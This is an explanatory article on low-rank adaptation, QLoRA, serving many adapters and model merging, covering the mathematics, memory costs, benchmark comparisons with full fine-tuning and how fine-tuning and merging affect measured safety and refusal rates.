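# Low-Rank Adapters and Model Merging: How They Work and What They Do to Behaviour and Safety

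## What are fine-tuning, adapters and model merging?

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already been trained, usually on a smaller, narrower dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original network fixed and trains only a small set of added weights. Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained networks into one network, usually without further training. People who adapt openly released language models use both techniques, often together, and both can change a model's behaviour in ways that its original developer never tested.

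### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A neural network is a chain of layers, and most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplication by a weight matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. The layer receives a list of $k$ numbers, multiplies it by a table with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and outputs a list of $d$ numbers. The numbers in the table are called weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them. Most current language models are Transformers, which are stacks of near-identical blocks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) counts six weight matrices in each block of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Four belong to attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and two belong to the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the model's weights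 at one moment of training. In practice, releasing a model openly means publishing a checkpoint.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. The leading models have more than a trillion parameters and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company. Later training uses far less data and covers a narrower range of behaviour. It includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses to teach the model to answer questions. A model that has only been pretrained might follow a question with more questions. Safety training makes the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. These later stages overlap and use the same two methods: supervised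 fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written answers token by token, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

The base model is the network that a given round of fine-tuning starts from. The term can be confusing because many developers reserve it for networks that have only been pretrained, but people also fine-tune models that have been through every training stage. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, exists as a pretrained checkpoint and as an "Instruct" version. The difference matters for safety because a network that has only been pretrained has no safety training to lose.

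### Why full fine-tuning is costly

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each new task produces a checkpoint as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 GB, and a hundred task-specific copies about 35 TB.

Training also needs much more memory than running the finished model. For each weight, the training program computes a gradient, which is the rate and direction in which the error changes as that weight changes. The usual optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Sebastian Raschka, who writes tutorials on machine learning, lists 14 GB for the weights at 16-bit precision and 56 GB for Adam's averages at 32-bit precision. Gradients at 16 bits add another 14 GB, and some set-ups keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights,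 which adds 28 GB. With that copy, the total is 112 GB, or 16 GB per billion parameters. Li and colleagues use the same rule of thumb to estimate 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. The rule excludes the intermediate results held in memory while the program processes each batch of text. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as generating text with the same model.

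### Matrix rank

Most of the savings in LoRA come from a property of matrices called rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix. Take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand column of $M$ is twice the left-hand one, so multiplying $M$ by any pair of numbers gives a multiple of $(1,3)$. For example, the input $(1,0)$ gives $(1,3)$, and $(0,1)$ gives $(2,6)$. All outputs lie on one line, so $M$ has rank 1. If the 6 were a 5, neither column would be a multiple of the other, the outputs would cover the whole plane, and the rank would be 2.

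A rank-1 matrix is always a column times a row, as above. Storing the column and row instead of the full matrix saves nothing for a two-by-two table, which takes four numbers either way. But a weight matrix in GPT-3 can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries, while a column and a row of that length hold 24,576 numbers in total. A matrix of rank $r$ needs $r$ such pairs. LoRA trains its change to each weight matrix as pairs like these and leaves the original matrix unchanged.

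### Lighter methods before LoRA

Adapters offered a way to avoid a full copy of the model per task before LoRA did. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) froze BERT, a 2018 Google language model, and inserted two small new layers, called adapters, into each Transformer block. They took the idea from Rebuffi and colleagues (2017). Each adapter reduces its $d$ input numbers to a much smaller number, $m$, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to $d$ numbers and adds it to the original input. When its weights are near zero, an adapter therefore passes its input through almost unchanged, so training starts from what the network could already do. Training could fail if it started too far from that point.

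Adapters scored an average of 80.0 on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning needed nine times BERT's parameters to cover nine tasks, while adapters needed 1.3 times. The gap in score between the two methods was also 0.4 points on seventeen other classification tasks, tested with a smaller BERT.

Inserted layers slow a model down because they remain in the network after training, and the hardware has to process them one after another. Hu and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model. For a single short input, a forward pass took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the design. With 32 longer inputs at a time, the slowdown shrank to 2 or 3 per cent, so it mainly affects services that answer one user at a time.

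Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, left the layers as they were and trained something to put in front of the input. Their prefix is a short series of vectors, ten by default, that the model attends to as if they were "virtual tokens". No real words correspond to them. The method trains the prefix's values at every layer, which gives it more influence than a written prompt of the same length. (Training those values directly proved unstable, so Li and Liang generated them with an auxiliary network, which they discarded at the end.)

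Prefixes with 0.1 per cent as many parameters as the model matched full fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences, but did worse at summarizing news articles. On ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, full fine-tuning scored 37.25, a 0.1 per cent prefix scored 35.05 and a 2 per cent prefix scored 36.05. Prefixes also take up part of the text length that the model can handle. Hu and colleagues found that they were hard to train and that results did not improve steadily as the prefix grew.

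In most writing on language models, "adapter" now means LoRA's pair of small matrices, which sit beside a weight matrix rather than between layers.

### Fine-tuning in a small subspace

Both methods suggested that fine-tuning needs far fewer free numbers than a network has weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out to measure how few. The intrinsic dimension of a training problem is the smallest number of dimensions in which one can solve it to a chosen level of precision. To estimate it they wrote the model's $D$ weights as

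$$\theta=\theta_0+Pv,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained weights, $v$ is a list of only $d$ numbers that starts at zero, and $P$ is a fixed random projection from $d$ dimensions up to $D$. Training changes $v$ and nothing else. Each entry of $v$ works like a dial that shifts all the weights together in one fixed random pattern. The estimate, $d_{90}$, is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90 per cent of the score of full fine-tuning. Stored as an ordinary table, $P$ would have taken 1.42 TB for RoBERTa-Large (a Facebook model of about 355 million parameters) at $d=1000$, so they used a structured random transform that a computer can apply without writing the table out.

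RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 for a similar task with questions and about a hundred times as much training data. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. This version of the method also learned one scaling factor per layer; without those factors, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 numbers for the paraphrase task. Across more than a dozen models, the larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimension. In a RoBERTa-Base model that the team pretrained from scratch, intrinsic dimension fell steadily during pretraining, although the model never saw the later tasks. The team interprets this as evidence that pretraining builds a kind of compression scheme for language tasks, within which any one task has a short description.

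The 90 per cent threshold is looser than it sounds because it applies to the score, not to the improvement from fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 per cent accuracy, 76.5 per cent is enough, and random guessing on a two-way question already gives 50 per cent. However, a random subspace is a crude choice, so a better-chosen one could well need fewer numbers.

A weight change can have low intrinsic dimension without having low rank. For example, a random pattern spread over a whole weight matrix generally has full rank, even if a single parameter controls it. Hu and colleagues cite the intrinsic-dimension finding as the inspiration for LoRA, but their hypothesis that the change to each weight matrix has low rank went further and needed its own experiments.

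More recent work has trained far fewer parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using only 13 trainable parameters (26 bytes in total) and report 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. The size of the gain depends on the starting score, which the paper gives as 76 per cent in the text and 88.2 per cent in a table that takes its untrained scores from another group. The table's average over six mathematics benchmarks is more informative. It rises from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 55.2 with full fine-tuning, so training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

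The result has other limits. It depends on reinforcement learning; supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent on GSM8K. The subspace is less random than the one in the 2020 experiments, because it starts from the directions in which each weight matrix already acts most strongly. Morris and colleagues also found that Meta's Llama models needed more parameters for the same task, and they raise the possibility that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

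When there are only a few parameters to tune, it can be done without gradients. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tuned one to four parameters by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next. Across ten models from four families, this matched or beat reinforcement learning on average, with about 30 per cent of the training computation. The advantage was clearest on Qwen's 7-billion-parameter pretrained and mathematics models, and the two methods performed roughly equally on the others.

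Twenty-six bytes cannot hold much new knowledge of mathematics, so the tuning more likely draws out ability the network already had. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour can change.

### Two meanings of "merge"

Hu and colleagues use "merging" to mean multiplying LoRA's two small matrices together and adding the product to the frozen weight matrix beside them. Morris and colleagues still use the word this way in 2026, but "folding in" is a clearer name. The sum has the same shape as the original matrix, so the model runs at its original speed, and subtracting the product recovers the original weights. Folding in does not change the model's behaviour because, apart from rounding, the network computes exactly what the base model and its adapter computed side by side.

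*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines model merging as combining the parameters of several neural networks into a single model without additional training. The simplest method averages each weight across the source models. Other methods add up task vectors, which are the differences in weights between each fine-tuned model and its base. Nobody has observed how the resulting network behaves, so its quality has to be tested.

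Merging differs from ensembling, an older practice in which several models run on the same input and their predictions are averaged. An ensemble of five models needs five models' worth of memory and computation for every answer, while a merge of five needs only as much as one. The outputs can also differ, because averaging weights is not the same as averaging answers. Suppose a toy network has two layers with one weight each, so it multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. If one copy has $a=b=2$ and another has $a=b=-2$, both multiply their input by 4, and so does an ensemble of the two. Averaging their weights gives $a=b=0$, so the merged network always outputs zero. Real networks trained separately from scratch can fail in much the same way. Models fine-tuned from one shared base usually stay close enough together for averaging to work, and Song and Zheng call that shared starting point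 the single most important factor.

### Two measures of safety

Studies of safety after fine-tuning or merging mostly report a harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when the test uses plain questions rather than attacks.

A model that refuses every request is useless but has a perfect harmful-response rate of zero, so we must also measure benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that the model answers. Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 harmful requests and 96 of 100 harmless ones, and after some repair it answers 2 and 60. Its harmful-response rate has more than halved, but it now refuses 40 of the 100 harmless requests, which few users would accept. Requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a server, are a good test of benign compliance because a model that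 has learned to refuse based on single words will refuse them.

Both rates depend on who or what decides whether a response counts as an answer. For example, a bad merge can produce a model that outputs gibberish. A program that only searches for refusal phrases will find none and count every output as an answer, so the model will appear dangerous on harmful requests and helpful on harmless ones. A judge who checks whether the output meets the request will count no answers, so the same model will appear perfectly safe but useless.

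## How does low-rank adaptation work?

LoRA leaves a network's weight matrices as they are and trains a small correction to some of them. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. With a LoRA adapter beside it, the layer behaves as if its matrix were

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The user chooses the rank $r$, which is usually far smaller than $d$ or $k$, and the constant $\alpha$. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$, but its rank cannot be higher than $r$.

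For an input $x$, the layer outputs

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax).$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the $k$ input numbers to $r$, and $B$ expands these to $d$ numbers, which the layer adds to its usual output. Unlike the adapters of Houlsby and colleagues, LoRA applies no nonlinear function between the two matrices, so their product $BA$ is a single matrix that can be added to the layer's original weights.

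### Starting values and gradients

Hu and colleagues fill $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. The product is then zero, so the network behaves exactly like its base model when training starts.

The gradients explain why only one of the two matrices starts at zero. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. For a single input,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\delta\,(Ax)^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top\delta\,x^\top.$$

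Each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor. $B$ starts at zero, so $A$'s gradient is zero at first, but $B$'s is not, because $A$ starts with random values. The first training step therefore changes only $B$, and later steps change both. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never learn.

As a small example, let $W_0$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let $r=\alpha=1$, $A=(1,\,-0.5)$ and $x=(2,1)$. Then $Ax=1.5$. $B$ starts at zero, so the output is $(2,1)$, the same as without an adapter. Suppose raising the first output would reduce the error, so that $\delta=(-1,0)$. The gradient for $B$ is $(-1.5,0)$, and a step against it with a learning rate of 0.1 gives $B=(0.15,0)$. The same input now produces $(2.225,\,1)$, although $W_0$ has not changed.

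LoRA saves much more memory than time. The training program never computes a gradient for $W_0$ and keeps no Adam averages for it, but it still has to multiply by $W_0$ twice, once to produce the output and once to carry the error signal back to earlier layers, whose adapters need it. Full fine-tuning adds a third multiplication of similar size to compute the gradient of $W_0$, so LoRA saves at most about a third of this work. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per chip with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA took about a quarter less time per token.

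### What the scaling factor does

$BA$ is a sum of $r$ products, each a column of $B$ times a row of $A$. A higher rank adds more terms, so at the same learning rate the sum would change faster. Dividing the sum by $r$ gives an average, which $\alpha$ then scales.

With Adam, changing $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, if one adjusts the starting values to match. Hu and colleagues therefore set $\alpha$ to the first rank they tried and did not tune it further. If that rank was 8, $\alpha/r$ is 1 at rank 8 and one eighth at rank 64. Thinking Machines found in 2025 that dividing by $r$ makes the best learning rate almost independent of rank, so one can try several ranks without searching for a new learning rate each time.

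Folding in uses the same scaled product. To switch a folded-in model to another task, the user subtracts one adapter's product and adds another's.

### The GPT-3 example

For one of GPT-3's 12,288-by-12,288 attention matrices, $B$ and $A$ at rank 4 each have $12{,}288\times4=49{,}152$ entries. The adapter therefore has 98,304 parameters, beside the matrix's 151 million. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted only two of the four attention matrices, the query and value matrices. (Attention compares a query from one position in the text with a key from every position it can see, and uses the results to decide how much of each position's value to pass on.) GPT-3 has 96 layers, so the total is

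$$96\times2\times98{,}304=18{,}874{,}368$$

parameters, about 0.01 per cent of the model. At two bytes each, they fill a file of about 36 MB (the paper gives roughly 35). A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up 354 GB in total, because they all share one base model.

Memory use during training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Almost all of the remaining memory held the frozen model, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at two bytes each. A smaller adapter could therefore save almost no additional memory.

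The paper tested GPT-3 on WikiSQL, in which the model turns a question into a database query, and on MultiNLI, in which it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The scores below are the percentage of validation examples answered correctly. They varied between runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI.

| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL | MultiNLI |
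|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 |
| Biases only (constants that layers add to their output) | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 |
| Prefix at every layer | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 |
| Inserted adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 |

On WikiSQL, the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is within the noise. On MultiNLI, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by two points, but training only the biases also beat full fine-tuning, by 1.5 points. The full fine-tuning run was therefore probably weak on this task, through overfitting or poor settings, which makes LoRA's lead weaker evidence for the method than it seems.

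Inserted adapter layers performed almost as well as LoRA on both tasks, so their main disadvantage was the delay they add when the model processes short inputs one at a time. A LoRA adapter avoids this delay once it is merged into the model's weights.

LoRA also worked well with little training data. With 100 MultiNLI examples, it scored 63.8%, compared with 60.2% for full fine-tuning and 37.6% for a prefix placed only at the input. Random guessing would score 33.3%. With 1,000 or 10,000 examples, LoRA and full fine-tuning were about equal.

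These results are from 2021 and cover fairly narrow tasks on a model that was unusually large for the time. Later comparisons with larger datasets and better-tuned baselines found clearer limits to low-rank adaptation.

### How low can the rank be?

Hu and colleagues varied the rank from 1 to 64 and found almost no difference in GPT-3's scores. With adapters on the query and value matrices, the model scored 73.4 on WikiSQL at rank 1 and 73.5 at rank 64. On MultiNLI, it scored 91.3 and 91.4.

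The choice of which matrices to adapt mattered more than the rank. Rank-64 adapters on the query matrices alone had about 151 million trainable parameters and scored 70.0 on WikiSQL. Rank-1 adapters on both the query and value matrices scored higher with only 4.7 million. For a fixed number of parameters, adapting more matrices at a lower rank worked better.

Raising the adapters' rank in the same attention matrices left GPT-3's WikiSQL scores flat, but the model could still improve. Combining rank-64 adapters with a trained prefix at the input raised the score to 76.2.

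On GPT-2 medium, rank mattered slightly more. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, rose from 68.7 at rank 1 to 70.4 at rank 4, then fell to 69.4 at rank 1,024. However, Hu and colleagues had tuned some settings at rank 4, which may have favoured that rank.

According to the paper, a low rank may not always be enough. For example, if the task is in a different language from the one used in pretraining, retraining the whole model could certainly outperform LoRA with a small $r$.

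### What the learned update changes

To find out why rank 1 did so well, Hu and colleagues trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 on the same model and compared the directions in which the adapters act. They found these directions with singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. They then measured how much the two sets of directions overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

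The strongest directions in the two adapters largely matched, with an overlap above 0.5, but the remaining directions mostly did not. Two rank-64 runs from different random starts also shared some of their strongest directions, whereas two random matrices shared none. The paper suggests that training reliably finds a few useful directions and that the rest may be mostly noise.

They then compared the update with the original matrix, using the query matrix $W_q$ in layer 48. The measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. By this measure $W_q$ has size 61.95 and the rank-4 update 6.91. The team next measured how much of $W_q$ lies in the update's own four directions:

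- In the update's four directions, $W_q$ has size 0.32.
- In four random directions, it has size 0.02.
- In its own four strongest directions, it has size 21.67.

So the update lies mostly outside the directions that $W_q$ already emphasizes, but $W_q$ has a larger effect in the update's directions than in random ones. Dividing 6.91 by 0.32 gives what Hu and colleagues call an amplification factor of about 21.5. They conclude that LoRA may amplify features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasize. At rank 64 the factor falls to about 2, which they attribute to the many extra directions that the task does not need.

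I think the factor of 21.5 is easy to misread, because a large factor cannot show that the update amplifies something already present. An update of the same size in four random directions would have a factor of about 345, since $W_q$ does almost nothing there. The better evidence is that $W_q$ has a norm of 0.32 in the update's directions, sixteen times the 0.02 it has in random ones. Even so, 0.32 is tiny beside the full norm of 61.95, and the figures come from one matrix in one of 96 layers. They fit the idea that fine-tuning draws out abilities the model already has, but an update that adds something new where $W_q$ does little could produce similar numbers.

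### QLoRA: adapters over a 4-bit model

LoRA stores no gradients or optimizer averages for the frozen weights, so the weights themselves take up most of the memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrinks them by storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program has to round the weights. It splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and divides every weight in a block by the block's largest absolute value, which puts them all between −1 and 1. It then rounds each result to the nearest of 16 allowed values and stores the divisor so that it can undo the scaling later. Small blocks limit the effect of outliers. If one weight is 20 times as large as the others in its block, the division pushes the others close to zero, where only a few of the 16 values are available, but weights in other blocks are unaffected.

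Trained weights usually follow a bell curve around zero, with few near the extremes, so evenly spaced values would be wasteful. QLoRA's number format, 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), spaces its values so that each would represent about the same number of weights from such a curve. The values are closer together near zero, and zero is represented exactly. Dettmers and colleagues compared formats by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged over models of up to 13 billion parameters. Perplexity was 27.4 with NF4, 29.5 and 31.1 with two 4-bit floating-point formats, and 34.3 with 4-bit integers.

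The divisors also take up space. A 32-bit divisor for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. "Double quantization" compresses the divisors to 8 bits, in groups of 256 that each have a 32-bit divisor of their own, so the overhead becomes

$$\frac{8}{64}+\frac{32}{64\times256}\approx0.127$$

bits per weight. For a model with 65 billion parameters, this saves about 3 GB. QLoRA also uses paged optimizers, which move Adam's averages to the computer's main memory when the graphics processor (GPU) runs short and bring them back when the next update needs them.

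The 4-bit numbers are only for storage. Whenever the network uses a weight matrix, the program first converts it back to 16 bits. During training, the error signal passes back through the converted matrix to the adapters, which stay at 16 bits and are the only weights that change. The rounding error stays in the base model throughout, so the adapters can learn to compensate for it.

These steps cut the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model (Meta's 2023 series) from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the 4-bit base model took up 5,048 MB and a typical set of adapters only 26 MB, so adding more adapters takes little extra memory. Dettmers and colleagues matched full fine-tuning on LLaMA 7B when they put adapters on all the linear layers, but not when they used only the query and value matrices. The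 rank of the adapters made no difference in their tests.

There is good evidence that QLoRA matches 16-bit LoRA despite the rounding. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters averaged 53.1 per cent after QLoRA training with NF4 and 53.0 per cent after 16-bit LoRA. The average was 52.2 per cent with ordinary 4-bit floating-point numbers.

The paper also claims that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning, but it tests this directly only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. For Google's 11-billion-parameter T5, it reports scores of 60.7 for 16-bit LoRA and 60.9 for QLoRA, against a full fine-tuning score of 62.0 that it did not replicate. One score from someone else's training run is not enough to establish whether QLoRA falls short of full fine-tuning at this size, but the three scores suggest that any loss came from LoRA and not from the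 4-bit storage.

Folding the adapter into the model's weights can introduce errors with QLoRA. If the user adds the adapter to the 4-bit weights and rounds the sum to 4 bits again, the rounding can erase part of what the adapter learned. Adding it to the original 16-bit weights avoids this, but those weights differ slightly from the 4-bit weights the adapter was trained with. The merged model needs testing in either case. Keeping the adapter separate avoids both problems.

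QLoRA is still in use. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) uses NF4, double quantization and paged optimizers through Hugging Face's open-source libraries. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) describes QLoRA's combination of 4-bit frozen weights and 16-bit adapters.

### Serving many adapters from one model

Folding an adapter into the model's weights works well for a service that offers one fine-tuned model. But a company that hosts adapters for hundreds of customers would need hundreds of full copies of the model, or would have to add and subtract adapters between requests. Hu and colleagues noted that a server cannot easily process requests for different folded-in adapters in the same batch.

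This is inefficient because a GPU can process many requests together in little more time than one. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the weights from memory, but it can use the same read for many requests. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, measured 11 milliseconds per step for one short request and 13 milliseconds for 32. With longer texts, the time only doubled, from 17 to 34 milliseconds. But requests can only share this work if they use the same weights.

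If the server keeps the adapters separate, the requests share most of their weights. In the formula for $h$, the product $W_0x$ uses the same weights for every adapter, so the server can compute it for all requests together. It then computes $B(Ax)$ for each request with that request's own adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16, this second step needs less than 1 per cent as many multiplications as the first.

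Many small multiplications with different matrices can still be slow if the GPU does them one after another. Punica's main contribution was a GPU program that does them in parallel and groups requests that use the same adapter. Loading a new adapter from main memory takes about 2 milliseconds, so the server can fetch it while generating the next token for other users.

Chen and colleagues report that Punica achieves 12 times the throughput of existing systems and adds 2 milliseconds of delay per token. The comparison favours Punica because the other systems could only group requests for the same adapter, and in most tests they handled one to three requests at a time. When every request used the same adapter, Punica generated 1,044 tokens per second on a 7-billion-parameter model. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, generated 1,140, but it ran the base model without an adapter.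 The advantage therefore depends on having many adapters in use at once.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) focused on memory in *S-LoRA*. Their system keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests need. GPU memory also holds a cache of intermediate results for each user's text, which grows with the text. Loading and removing adapters and caches of different sizes can leave gaps too small to reuse. S-LoRA therefore divides the space into equal pages, each as long as one of the model's internal vectors. A cache for 300 tokens takes 300 pages for each table it stores, and an adapter matrix of rank 16 takes 16 pages, so either can use whatever pages are free.

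On one GPU with 80 GB of memory, S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, using a 7-billion-parameter model and rank-8 adapters. A server that kept a separate copy of the model for each adapter, with the adapter merged in, handled 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory at 100. S-LoRA barely slows down because the number of adapters in use at once depends on how many requests fit on the GPU, not on how many adapters are stored. Each adapter changes the model's behaviour, though, so a safety test of the base model doesn't cover any of the 2,000 adapted models on such a server.

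Sheng and colleagues also found that folding an adapter into the model's weights was faster when there was only one adapter. With more than two, switching between them took more time than folding in saved.

Later systems built on this work. *Compress then Serve* (2024) ran Punica's GPU program inside vLLM to serve compressed adapters. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes CaraServe, which starts processing a request on the CPU while the adapter is still loading onto the GPU.

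Serving many adapters together is now a standard feature. Thinking Machines says that vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, both support it. The choice of which matrices to adapt has also changed since 2021. Li and colleagues note that later methods often let the user choose the layers, and Thinking Machines recommends adapting all of them, especially the feed-forward layers that Hu and colleagues left frozen.

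## When does LoRA match full fine-tuning, and when does it fall short?

Results on GPT-3 in 2021 suggested that LoRA performs no worse than full fine-tuning, but two later studies seem to conflict with each other. In 2024, researchers at Columbia University and Databricks found that LoRA learned clearly less than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. In 2025, Thinking Machines found that the two methods perform equally well on most post-training datasets. Differences in the amount of training data explain much of this conflict. Many smaller comparisons also disagree because they apply LoRA to different layers and use different learning rates.

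### Code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B model on programming and mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each subject. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text from Python files or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used up to 16 passes through about 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems with solutions. The adapters had rank 16, 64 or 256 and covered every weight matrix in each Transformer block. The team searched for the best learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

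They measured learning with GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval for code. HumanEval has 164 problems, each solved by writing a short Python program that passes a set of tests. The table gives each method's highest score as a percentage.

| Training | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | HumanEval | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | GSM8K | 29.3 | 20.3 |
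| Code, instruction tuning | HumanEval | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | GSM8K | 64.2 | 63.4 |

In continued pretraining, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning grew with the amount of data. The rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens of code to roughly match the score that full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion. In mathematics, it never matched full fine-tuning's score at 4 billion tokens.

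In instruction tuning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at the highest rank, but lower ranks matched it only in mathematics. After four passes through the data, rank 64 scored 62.4 on GSM8K, close to full fine-tuning. On HumanEval, which tests coding, rank 64 scored 41.7 and rank 16 scored 35.8. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the model needs to change less for mathematics because problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is. When trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a general mixture of conversations and language tasks, even the lower ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

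The individual scores are uncertain because the team trained only one model per setting. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of problems alone. A difference of 0.1 points on HumanEval is too small to be informative, but the eight-point gap at rank 64 is probably real. The best evidence is that higher ranks scored better than lower ones on all four datasets.

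### What the model forgets

Training on a narrow subject can damage a model's other abilities. To measure this, Biderman and colleagues averaged accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday event), WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning when trained on code. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5 per cent and the rank-256 LoRA model 61.7. After instruction tuning on code, the averages were 41.4 for full fine-tuning and 50.9 for rank-64 LoRA. In mathematics the difference was very small. Rank-256 LoRA averaged 61.6 after continued pretraining and full fine-tuning 61.3, and after 16 passes of instruction tuning the averages were 56.7 and 55.9.

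A model that changes less will usually forget less, so these averages are of little use unless the models have also learned equally well. In instruction tuning on code, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning gave the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. LoRA also preserved the model's earlier abilities better than weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning.

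Biderman and colleagues then measured the rank of the weight changes that full fine-tuning makes. It was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, and it grew during training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact measure as the rank needed to explain 90 per cent of the change's variance. The high rank counts against the original idea that fine-tuning naturally produces low-rank changes, and Biderman and colleagues suggest it may be a reason for LoRA's lower scores. But nothing in full fine-tuning keeps its changes low-rank, even when a low-rank change would work as well. In mathematics instruction tuning, rank 64 came within two points of full fine-tuning.

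The two methods can also change the weights differently even when they perform similarly. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) trained the small RoBERTa-base model on six classification tasks, using adapters of rank 1 to 64. According to Alderete and colleagues' summary of the results, LoRA came close to full fine-tuning in accuracy but added singular directions nearly orthogonal to the pretrained ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these "intruder dimensions" and show that they cause forgetting.

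Such a direction can be a mixture of all the matrix's original singular directions in small, equal amounts. RoBERTa-base works with lists of 768 numbers, and the 768 singular directions of one of its square weight matrices span the whole space. An equal mixture of them has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.036$ with each one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. If an adapter acts strongly along such a mixture, the mixture becomes one of the dominant directions of the combined matrix. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over many directions, and Biderman and colleagues found that it barely alters the strengths of the original ones.

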